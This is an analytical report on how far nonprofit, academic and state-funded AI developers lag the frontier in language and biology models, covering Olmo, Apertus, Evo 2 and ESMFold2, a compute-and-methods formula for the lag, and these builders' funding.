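Comparisons with open-weight models are cleaner because their sizes are public. The Olmo 3 chat model with 7 billion weights matched or beat Gemma 3 models of similar size, which Google had released eight months earlier, but it was still behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were almost seven months old. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model also trailed Qwen3. Ai2 was therefore more than six months behind companies that built open models of the same size. Lambert concedes that it was far from the frontier "even when within size buckets". Ai2 came close to Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens, which is impressive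 as research but does not shorten the lag.

Ai2's latest models are smaller still. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models from 30 November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion weights, for researchers with modest computing resources. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the largest model's score from 37.4% to 77.3% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Olmicro still performs worse than some base models that specialise in mathematics and code, and newer models such as Qwen3.5 do better on long texts. Olmicro does not bring Ai2 closer to the frontier, but Ai2 did not design it for that purpose.

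### The distance from company-built open models

When Olmo 3 came out on 20 November 2025, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was a Qwen3 reasoning model from July, with 145.8 points. The first closed model at that level was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April. Qwen3 was therefore 100 days behind when it was released and 218 days behind when Olmo 3 came out. Olmo 3 was 338 or 434 days behind.

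Noncommercial models were thus about four to seven months further behind than company-built open ones on that date. The difference is larger when each model is compared at its own release, where Olmo 3's lag was three to four times Qwen3's. Olmo 3's gap in points was about two to three times as wide as Qwen3's (14 to 22 points versus 8).

The gap has since grown, at least for Ai2. In his October 2026 lecture, Lambert listed four major open-weight releases from companies in 2026, but his list of fully open models for research ended with Olmo 3. If Olmo 3.1 remains Ai2's strongest language model, it was 716 or 812 days (about two years) behind on 3 December 2026. The best company-built open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's index. These figures come from different indexes, but that can hardly explain an eightfold gap.

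In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert estimates that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. Olmo 3 was within that range when it came out but no longer is. Lambert also writes that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

### How firmly the first premise holds

Premise 1 is fairly well supported for Ai2. Every reasonable comparison puts Olmo 3 about a year behind the frontier at release, though the exact number of months is uncertain, and Ai2 has published no larger successor. Apertus and Marin are probably further behind, but the evidence is indirect. K2-V2 and EuroLLM have no comparable scores, so they can't be counted as support for the premise.

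The serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a score for K2 Horizon, which IFM published in September 2026, four months after Epoch AI's table ends. Its largest version has more than ten times as many weights as Olmo 3. If it scored well, that could disprove the premise that noncommercial language models lag far behind the frontier.

To lag the frontier by less than six months, K2 Horizon would need to score above roughly 157.7 in Epoch AI's table, the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March 2026. That is 6 points more than Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the table, and at least 18 more than Olmo 3. A gain that large over Olmo 3 within ten months is unlikely, given that the frontier itself rises by 14 points a year, but a single test of K2 Horizon would be better evidence than any inference from Olmo.

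## Biology models built by academic and nonprofit groups

Academic and nonprofit groups are much closer to the frontier in biology than in language. In May 2026 the nonprofit Biohub released a protein model that beat Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 on two standard tests, and the best-known open model of DNA also comes from a nonprofit. The first premise of the argument for ignoring these groups is that they are far behind. That is wrong for parts of biology, though companies still lead in others, notably drug design.

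### What DNA and protein models do

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T. A DNA language model trains on genomes and learns to predict each letter from the ones before it, much as a chatbot learns from text. The model gives a low probability to sequences that evolution rarely produces. A researcher can therefore compare the probabilities of a gene with and without a mutation. A large drop suggests that the mutation is harmful. The model can also write new DNA one letter at a time.

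Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. A structure prediction model takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts where the protein's atoms will be, including when the protein attaches to another molecule. In protein design, a researcher instead chooses a task, such as attaching to a molecule on a cancer cell, and the model generates proteins that might do it. A laboratory then has to make and test them to find out whether they work.

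### Evo 2 and AlphaGenome 2

Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, built the DNA model Evo 2 with partners that include Stanford, Berkeley and Nvidia. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on DNA from every domain of life. Without training specifically on disease, Evo 2 set a record at predicting which mutations outside the protein-coding parts of human DNA are harmful. It also generated sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. Nearly 70% of the genes in them resembled known protein families, up from 18% for the first Evo. The team checked the genes by computer, which doesn't establish that such a genome would work in a cell.

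The larger version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, almost all of them single letters of DNA. The usual approximation gives

6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is also the estimate that Brixi and colleagues publish. Their figures for other models put it in context:

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA, nonprofit | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
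| ESM3 | proteins, company | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| xTrimo | proteins, company | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | language, company | 3.64 × 10²⁵ |

Arc used about twice as much compute as went into ESM3. Because ESM3 and xTrimo model proteins, the table compares the size of the effort, not how well the models perform.

The Swiss universities spent almost three times as much compute on Apertus as Arc spent on Evo 2, yet Apertus is still far behind the language frontier. The same amount of compute gets a developer closer to the frontier in biology because companies have scaled up biology models much less. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the largest training runs in biology are about a hundred times smaller than those at the AI frontier. Epoch also thinks a shortage of good data limits progress in biology more than a shortage of compute does. Villalobos and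 Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that compute for biology models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that.

Arc reached this scale with Nvidia's help. According to Nvidia, Arc trained the largest Evo 2 model on 2,048 H100 chips in a cloud service it could use through their partnership.

The strongest company model of DNA is probably AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind released on 11 November 2026. It takes in a million letters of DNA and a cell type, and predicts how active the genes will be in that cell. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that the model found twice as many of the DNA variants that change gene activity as earlier models did, at a setting where 90% of its picks were right. Google very likely leads on this task. But AlphaGenome 2 is built for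 prediction and Evo 2 also writes DNA, so a single figure for the lag between them in months would mean little.

Evo 2 is clearly more available than AlphaGenome 2. Anyone can download Evo 2 with its code and training data, while Google offers AlphaGenome 2 through an interface and has not released the weights, according to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads of the model from Hugging Face in its first year. In July 2026, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* still described Evo 2 as a key reference model in the field because of its scale and openness.

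### Protein models and AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules, in May 2024. Academic groups set out to build open equivalents, and about six months later a group at MIT published Boltz-1, which was roughly as accurate.

The OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit with academic and industry members, took longer but published more. Its March 2026 update of OpenFold3 came 22 months after AlphaFold 3 and included the training data and training code. The updated model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule but remained weak on antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets.

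Biohub's ESMFold2, released on 27 May 2026, beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets and how proteins attach to each other (Biohub, 2026). Biohub then used the model to design proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36–88% of the small proteins and 15–29% of the antibody-based designs attached to their target, depending on the target.

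By then AlphaFold 3 was no longer the best company model, because Isomorphic Labs had announced its drug design system, IsoDDE, on 10 February. On a test with unfamiliar proteins and drugs, IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in about 23%, according to Dubach in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. On antibodies, IsoDDE did 2.3 times as well as AlphaFold 3 and almost 20 times as well as MIT's newer open model, Boltz-2. Isomorphic keeps the system private, and *An AlphaFold 4* quotes a scientist working on open versions of AlphaFold as saying "we know nothing of the details".

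ESMFold2 has a short lag on antibodies by the method used for language models. It beat AlphaFold 3, so the first company model at its level may well have been IsoDDE, which was 106 days older. In that case, ESMFold2 was three and a half months behind, or not behind at all if it is the better of the two. The lag would be longer if another company had passed that level before February. Biohub's and Isomorphic's comparisons have only AlphaFold 3 in common, so they don't show which model is better, and the gap in accuracy could be wide even if the lag is short.

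For drugs, companies appear to be ahead. IsoDDE, a company model, had doubled AlphaFold 3's score on unfamiliar cases just before OpenFold3 became competitive with AlphaFold 3. How far noncommercial builders lag therefore depends on the field and, within protein modelling, on the type of molecule.

It is harder to tell how far, if at all, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design lags behind the frontier. Its models include RFdiffusion, which proposes new protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which finds amino acid sequences likely to fold into a given shape. Its director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and GeekWire (2024) counted the institute among the world's leaders, along with Google DeepMind. A design succeeds if the protein works in a laboratory, but groups choose different targets, so their success rates can't easily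 be used to measure a lag.

Universities built most of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's survey, which covers models from September 2024 onwards, but companies are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch classes as notable. This is partly because the notable group includes general language models such as GPT-5.2. However, the survey may also understate companies' position, because Epoch has little information about models that drug companies keep in-house, and some of those may be better than anything published.

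### The protein designers' commitments

The scientists behind these models have coordinated as individuals, on safety rather than speed. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design held a summit modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had drawn up guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), the statement that resulted, contains ten voluntary promises.

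By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including Baker, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia, who helps lead OpenFold, and Regina Barzilay of MIT, whose group worked on Boltz. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who jointly supervised Evo 2, also signed, as did Alexander Rives, now Biohub's head of science. The list covers noncommercial builders far better than the Seoul commitments did. Two Google DeepMind researchers also signed.

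The most concrete promise is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Signatories also promise to

- evaluate their software for safety and security risks, and reduce any meaningful risk they find;
- review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings;
- report concerning research practices.

One suggested way to keep the promise about evaluation is to limit the release of a system whose risks cannot be resolved. But the default is openness, and the statement does not restrict how capable a model may become or how fast anyone may build it. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* points out that the signatures do not bind universities or companies, and the organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the promises.

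Practice across the field falls well short of the statement's commitments. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a reported test for dangerous capabilities, and most of those were leading language models. Among the other models, 1.4% had any documented safeguard. These figures include non-signatories, so they don't prove that signatories broke their commitments, but the statement has clearly not made testing routine.

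In June 2026, academic and company leaders signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and keep records. NSCEB (2026), the US government's biotechnology commission, counted 69 signatories. They included Baker and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Screening has an advantage over any agreement among model builders. A protein designed on a computer can do no harm until someone makes it, so screening at the supplier applies whichever model the customer used.

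### The viral data left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is one of the few biology models with a documented safeguard. The team removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. In the team's tests, Evo 2's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the versions of these proteins it generated were close to random.

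The exclusion therefore worked in the model as released, but it may not last. Brixi and colleagues themselves warned that further training for a specific task might get around it. Epoch AI's later review also notes that, for open models in general, anyone with the weights can train them further and may recover a missing ability. Epoch concludes that having a safeguard is not evidence that a model can't be misused.

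### Whether agreements on general AI cover biology models

Biology models are irrelevant to a pacing agreement concerned only with general capability, even if a nonprofit leads the world in protein structure. The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models, and Evo 2 cannot write software, hold a conversation or carry out AI research.

The reply is weaker when an agreement is meant to prevent particular harms, because biological misuse is usually one of them. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, is devoted to safeguards against it. The usual concern about chatbots is that they could help a novice do what experts already can, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biology tools could extend what experts can do, and that policies written for chatbots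 may do little about this.

An agreement with a single compute threshold set for language models would miss every biology model in the table above. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 had two thresholds. It required developers to report on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. Evo 2's training compute is 44 times below the general threshold and 22 times above the biological one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but anyone drafting a new agreement would face the same problem.

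A biology model can be near the frontier without being dangerous. The abilities measured here are useful for medicine, and even the open letter on DNA screening calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed". Biology is therefore a real but limited exception to the premise. It matters for agreements that cover biological misuse whatever the type of model. Anyone drafting such an agreement would need to involve Arc, Biohub and the university laboratories, or else rely on controls at the DNA suppliers. The exception is not evidence that noncommercial builders are any closer to the frontier in language, coding or hacking.

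## How compute and methods determine the lag

Noncommercial language models are behind partly because their builders use less training compute than the leading companies and partly because they get less out of the compute they have. For Apertus, the two causes seem about equally important. Several Chinese companies have trained much better models than Apertus with less compute, so compute alone can't explain the lag. This bears on whether noncommercial builders will stay behind, because a builder can sometimes acquire better methods without buying more hardware.

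### A formula for the lag

Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Better methods contributed a factor of 25, and more training compute contributed a factor of 300,000.

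The formula for the lag uses four quantities:

- E_f is the effective compute of the frontier model.
- E_n is the effective compute of the noncommercial builder's model.
- g is the yearly growth rate of E_f, expressed as a natural logarithm. If E_f grows tenfold a year, g = ln 10 ≈ 2.3.
- L is the builder's lag in years.

Suppose that models with equal effective compute are equally capable, and that the frontier has grown at a steady rate. L years ago, the frontier's effective compute was E_f × e^(−gL). The builder's lag is the value of L at which this equals E_n:

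E_f × e^(−gL) = E_n, so L = ln(E_f / E_n) / g.

If the builder's own effective compute grows at a rate g_n, the logarithm of the ratio rises by g − g_n each year. The lag therefore changes by

(g − g_n) / g = 1 − g_n/g

years per year. A builder growing at half the frontier's rate loses six months a year. One that releases nothing new has g_n = 0 and loses twelve, as Ai2 has with its language models since Olmo 3.1. If the two rates are equal, the lag stays the same, even though the difference in the number of operations keeps widening.

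### Apertus against a run of 10²⁶ operations

EPFL's technical report puts the training compute of the larger Apertus model at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the usual approximation gives. To compare this with a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP, we assume for now that both developers use equally good methods. A then cancels out, and the ratio of the frontier run to Apertus is 14.8, whose natural logarithm is 2.70.

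Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If frontier runs stay the same size, only methods contribute to growth:

L = 2.70 / ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years, or 18 months.

If frontier runs also grow 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 6 × 4.5 = 27-fold:

L = 2.70 / ln 27 ≈ 0.8 years, or 10 months.

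For a given gap between the builder and the frontier, faster frontier growth means a shorter lag, because the frontier was at the builder's level more recently. But faster growth also means that the builder falls further behind sooner if it doesn't keep up.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lag if frontier runs stay the same size | Lag if they grow 4.5-fold a year |
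|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 10 months |
| Frontier run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 months | 7 months |
| Frontier run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 25 months | 14 months |
| Methods improve 2-fold a year | 47 months | 15 months |
| Methods improve 10-fold a year | 14 months | 9 months |
| Methods improve 50-fold a year | 8 months | 6 months |
| Builder's methods are a year old | 30 months | 16 months |

In the last row, methods are no longer assumed to be equal. A builder using last year's methods has one-sixth the A, which adds a year to the lag if the frontier grows through methods alone, or about six and a half months if larger runs also contribute.

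### How fast the frontier grows

The sixfold estimate comes from a simple model of capability:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The parameter k measures how much a developer gains from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a recipe. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

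The rate of improvement is very uncertain. The three Llama generations imply 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It also points out that some estimates treat every lab as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

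Fortunately, the lag depends on the total growth rate g, and that can be worked out without separating methods from compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Dividing by k gives

g = 0.55 / 0.168 ≈ 3.3,

or about 26-fold growth in effective compute a year. Since better methods supplied 0.297 of the 0.55 units, larger runs had to supply the other 0.253. That requires compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.253/0.168) ≈ 4.5 a year, which is the figure in the example. OpenAI's largest runs grew at nearly the same rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in just under two years, according to Epoch AI.

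Ten months is therefore a better estimate than 18 for how far the compute gap sets Apertus back. The 18-month figure assumes that training runs stay the same size while methods improve sixfold, which would make capability rise only about half as fast as it did in the data. If runs have stopped growing, methods must be improving much faster than sixfold to keep capability rising at the usual pace, and the lag is again about ten months. The lag ranges from 7 to 12 months with the separate values of k from the three Llama generations.

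There are signs that g is changing. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR estimated that one measure of OpenAI's training progress has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But capability scores haven't sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

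Noncommercial builders may also benefit from a faster rate of progress than the one Ho and colleagues measured among frontier models, because they usually try to reach a level that someone else has already reached. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to catch up falls much faster. At 60-fold a year, a run the size of Apertus would match today's 10²⁶ run in eight months. In the discussion of the post, a 16- to 26-fold annual fall is considered reasonable, though perhaps slightly high, which would give 10 to 12 months.

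### Open models with less compute than Apertus

Compute does not explain the whole lag. Epoch AI's estimates show that models trained with similar amounts of compute differ noticeably in capability.

| Open-weight model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2024 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 127.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130.6 |
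| Qwen3 235B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss universities) | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | none, probably below 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 used 14% less compute than Apertus and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 38% less, yet both probably score at least 15 points higher. But they are three to four months newer, so some of that difference is ordinary progress. Qwen3 is a cleaner comparison because it came out two months before Apertus. It used 29% less compute and still probably scores about 15 points higher, which is roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

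Ho and colleagues' model of capability allows an estimate of how much of Apertus's gap comes from compute. The ECI is a rescaled version of their measure, on which a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods adds about 9 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 models fit this well, since the largest used 32 times as much compute as the smallest and scores 13.5 points higher. GPT-5, the best model available when Apertus came out, used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times as much as Apertus. Compute therefore accounts for about 9 of the 19 or more points between them. Methods account for the rest, which is more than half the gap if Apertus would score well below 131.

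This split is rough because Epoch marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and the upper limit on Apertus's score comes indirectly from Ai2's comparison of base models. But only a very large error would change the conclusion about Qwen3. With methods as good as Alibaba's, the compute spent on Apertus should have been enough to score about 147. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level in April 2025, so the Swiss universities would have been about five months behind the frontier instead of more than a year.

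### Frontier runs below 10²⁶

The compute gap may also be smaller than many people thought. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

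In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thought this was probably true of Opus 5.5 as well. He considered the case where Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed that methods that became available in 2026 make compute about three times as effective, so a developer using them would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable, about fifteen times what went into Apertus. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's next large model would use around 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute alone would put a developer on Apertus's scale about 20 months behind a training run of that size.

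Larger runs have not reliably produced better models. GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 137.7 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 150.0 with less than a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 used about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most in Epoch AI's table, but scores 147.4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had found. Leading models have not all been very expensive to train, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Anthropic (Willison, 2025).

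Low compute at the frontier makes the leading companies' training runs easier for a nonprofit to match in size, but it also means that more of their lead comes from methods, many of which they keep secret. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, another developer with the same number of chips would get a weaker model.

It also affects rules based on training compute. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level it supported earlier. Every open model in the table above was trained with less compute than that.

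### Post-training

Efficiency of methods, the A in the formula, covers much more than better algorithms. Post-training is probably the clearest example, because some developers have used it to improve a model greatly without noticeably reducing its pretraining loss, which measures the model's error at its original task of predicting text.

Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

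The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 may have been larger than the gap between Apertus and the frontier. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught the newer models to reason at length before answering. So a builder with a good base model can still be far behind if it is slow to adopt such training, as Ai2 was with Olmo 3.

Post-training requires its own compute and many problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI says there is too little public information about post-training compute to estimate how quickly its efficiency improves. But early reasoning models seemed to need about a tenth of the compute to get the same results on some science and mathematics tests.

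### Data and learning from stronger models

Epoch also suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily, choose the mix of subjects carefully and add text that other models wrote for training. Epoch says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning.

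Apertus has unusually strict rules for its data. The team used only openly available sources and excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected. It also filtered post-training data by licence. About 40% of the pretraining text is in languages other than English, which helps Swiss users more than it raises scores on mostly English tests. EPFL does not report how much these choices reduce general capability, so how many months of the lag they explain is unknown. The project would presumably make the same choices even if it had more chips.

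Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a lot of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability while using about 3% of its training compute. Part of the saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the stronger model, but this doesn't matter to a follower, because someone else has already trained that model.

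Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because it lets a developer cheaply match what other models can already do but does little to push the frontier forward. Epoch thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within a few months, though it doubts that distillation accounts for all of the Chinese companies' progress. A university could use the same technique, and could legally distil from the growing number of strong open-weight models whose licences allow it. The lag of the best noncommercial models may therefore depend partly on how good the best company-built open models are.

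### Experiments before the final run

These comparisons count only the compute used to train the final model. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out which data and settings work. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes into this exploratory work. The final run would then be 18% of the total, so a developer would need about 5.6 times the published compute figure.

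This makes the compute gap hard to interpret. Two developers with final runs of the same size may have used very different amounts of compute on experiments, and the one that used more probably has better methods. Some of what appears above as a gap in methods may be a gap in compute that nobody has counted. Leading companies do devote a lot of compute to experiments. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has described experiments as essential before a long and costly run, because a developer wants to be sure of the recipe first. Outsiders can't yet compare these compute budgets properly, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, among other figures.

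Ai2 argues that open publication saves other builders from repeating its experiments. A builder that could skip all exploratory work would have 5.6 times as much compute for its final run. With g at 3.3, that would shorten its lag by about six months. The real saving must be much smaller, because a builder making a model of a different size or purpose would still need to run some experiments of its own. Still, sharing among noncommercial builders is worth more than its cost suggests, because experiments use so much of the total compute.

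Individual discoveries are usually worth less. The Apertus team's own changes to its model and training procedure improved efficiency by 30–40% in small tests, equivalent to one to two months of frontier progress. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, which has a different architecture, in some cases needed only about half as much training data as earlier models. A full doubling of efficiency is worth two and a half months.

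### Methods that work better at larger scale

A builder with less compute may benefit less from the frontier's methods, even if it copies them exactly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run. Other improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting the model's weights, helped about equally at every size.

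In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with an invented method that saves only about 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many current methods behave like this, the formula understates small builders' lag, because assuming equal methods gives them the same A as the frontier.

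The error is probably modest for Apertus. Its training run used only about fifteen times less compute than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Chinese companies got excellent results from smaller runs. The experiments that found the effect used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, millions of times less than Apertus, so they are weak evidence about differences among today's large models. The effect should matter more for builders that train with a thousandth of the frontier's compute.

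### Staff and unpublished knowledge

A lab needs people who know which of the thousands of published ideas are worth using and how to combine them in a training run that doesn't fail. The Apertus report lists 17 people in the core team and about 70 other contributors. Those numbers don't show how many worked full time or how experienced they were, and there is no good estimate of how many months of lag a larger team would remove.

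Companies regard their knowledge as valuable. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It would have little reason to do this if methods spread quickly on their own.

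Methods don't always stay secret, though, because researchers change jobs and Chinese companies publish much of what they learn. A nonprofit might improve its methods quickly by hiring a few people who have worked on large reasoning models, which would be easier than buying fifteen times as many chips. But it would be competing for those people with companies that can pay them far more.

### How fast a builder must grow to keep up

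Apertus 1.5 gives an idea of how the lag changes from year to year. It came out ten months after the first version, and its larger model was trained on 2 trillion extra tokens. By the usual approximation, this took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used for the first version, so total training compute grew by about 15% a year.

If the team's methods also improved sixfold a year, its growth rate was g_n = ln 6 + ln 1.15 ≈ 1.9. With g at 3.3, the lag would grow by

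1 − 1.9 / 3.3 ≈ 0.4 years,

or about five months a year. If its methods improved only threefold a year, it would lose seven or eight months. These figures assume that companies keep enlarging their runs 4.5-fold a year. If the frontier now advances almost entirely through methods, a builder with constant compute could keep up by learning those methods as fast as the companies develop them.

To keep its lag steady with sixfold better methods and larger training runs, the Swiss project would have to match the 4.5-fold annual growth in compute. Two years after the first Apertus, it would need a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the size of the original run.

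## The budgets and plans of nonprofit and state-funded builders

Most noncommercial builders of language models will fall further behind on the funding they have announced. A builder whose methods improve sixfold a year needs about 4.5 times as much training compute each year to keep its lag steady. Even if a dollar bought a third more compute each year, its training spending would have to more than triple annually. Ai2 has a fixed five-year award and has been releasing small models. Marin has grown quickly on a donation that lasts about a year. State institutes in Abu Dhabi and China have the best chance of catching up, but outsiders know little about their budgets.

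### Ai2's $152 million award

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Ai2 $75 million and Nvidia added $77 million, according to Ai2 (2025). The money, an average of about $30 million a year, is for a five-year project called OMAI, which also supports researchers at four universities. NSF tied the award to the White House AI Action Plan and its goal that the United States should produce "the leading open models".

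OMAI is meant to produce models for scientific fields such as materials science, biology and energy, as GeekWire reported, and not just a better chatbot. Part of the money goes into computing hardware.

### Ai2's departures and its main funder

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced on 12 March 2026 that he was leaving. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said. He added that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations. Hilf also said that Ai2 would keep working on Olmo and that its 2026 programmes were fully funded.

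Microsoft hired Farhadi later that month, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two research leaders. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led the Olmo project. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. They made up about 5% of a staff of roughly 200, but included many of the people who knew how to train Ai2's largest models. Lambert also left, and writes in Interconnects that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3, though he says Ai2 still has plenty of resources.

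A change in funding seems to have contributed to the departures. Ai2 now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions left by Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. According to people who spoke to GeekWire, the fund is replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with grants for specific proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical applications over open foundation models (general models that others can adapt). The fund's spokesperson said its strategies were still being developed and that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same".

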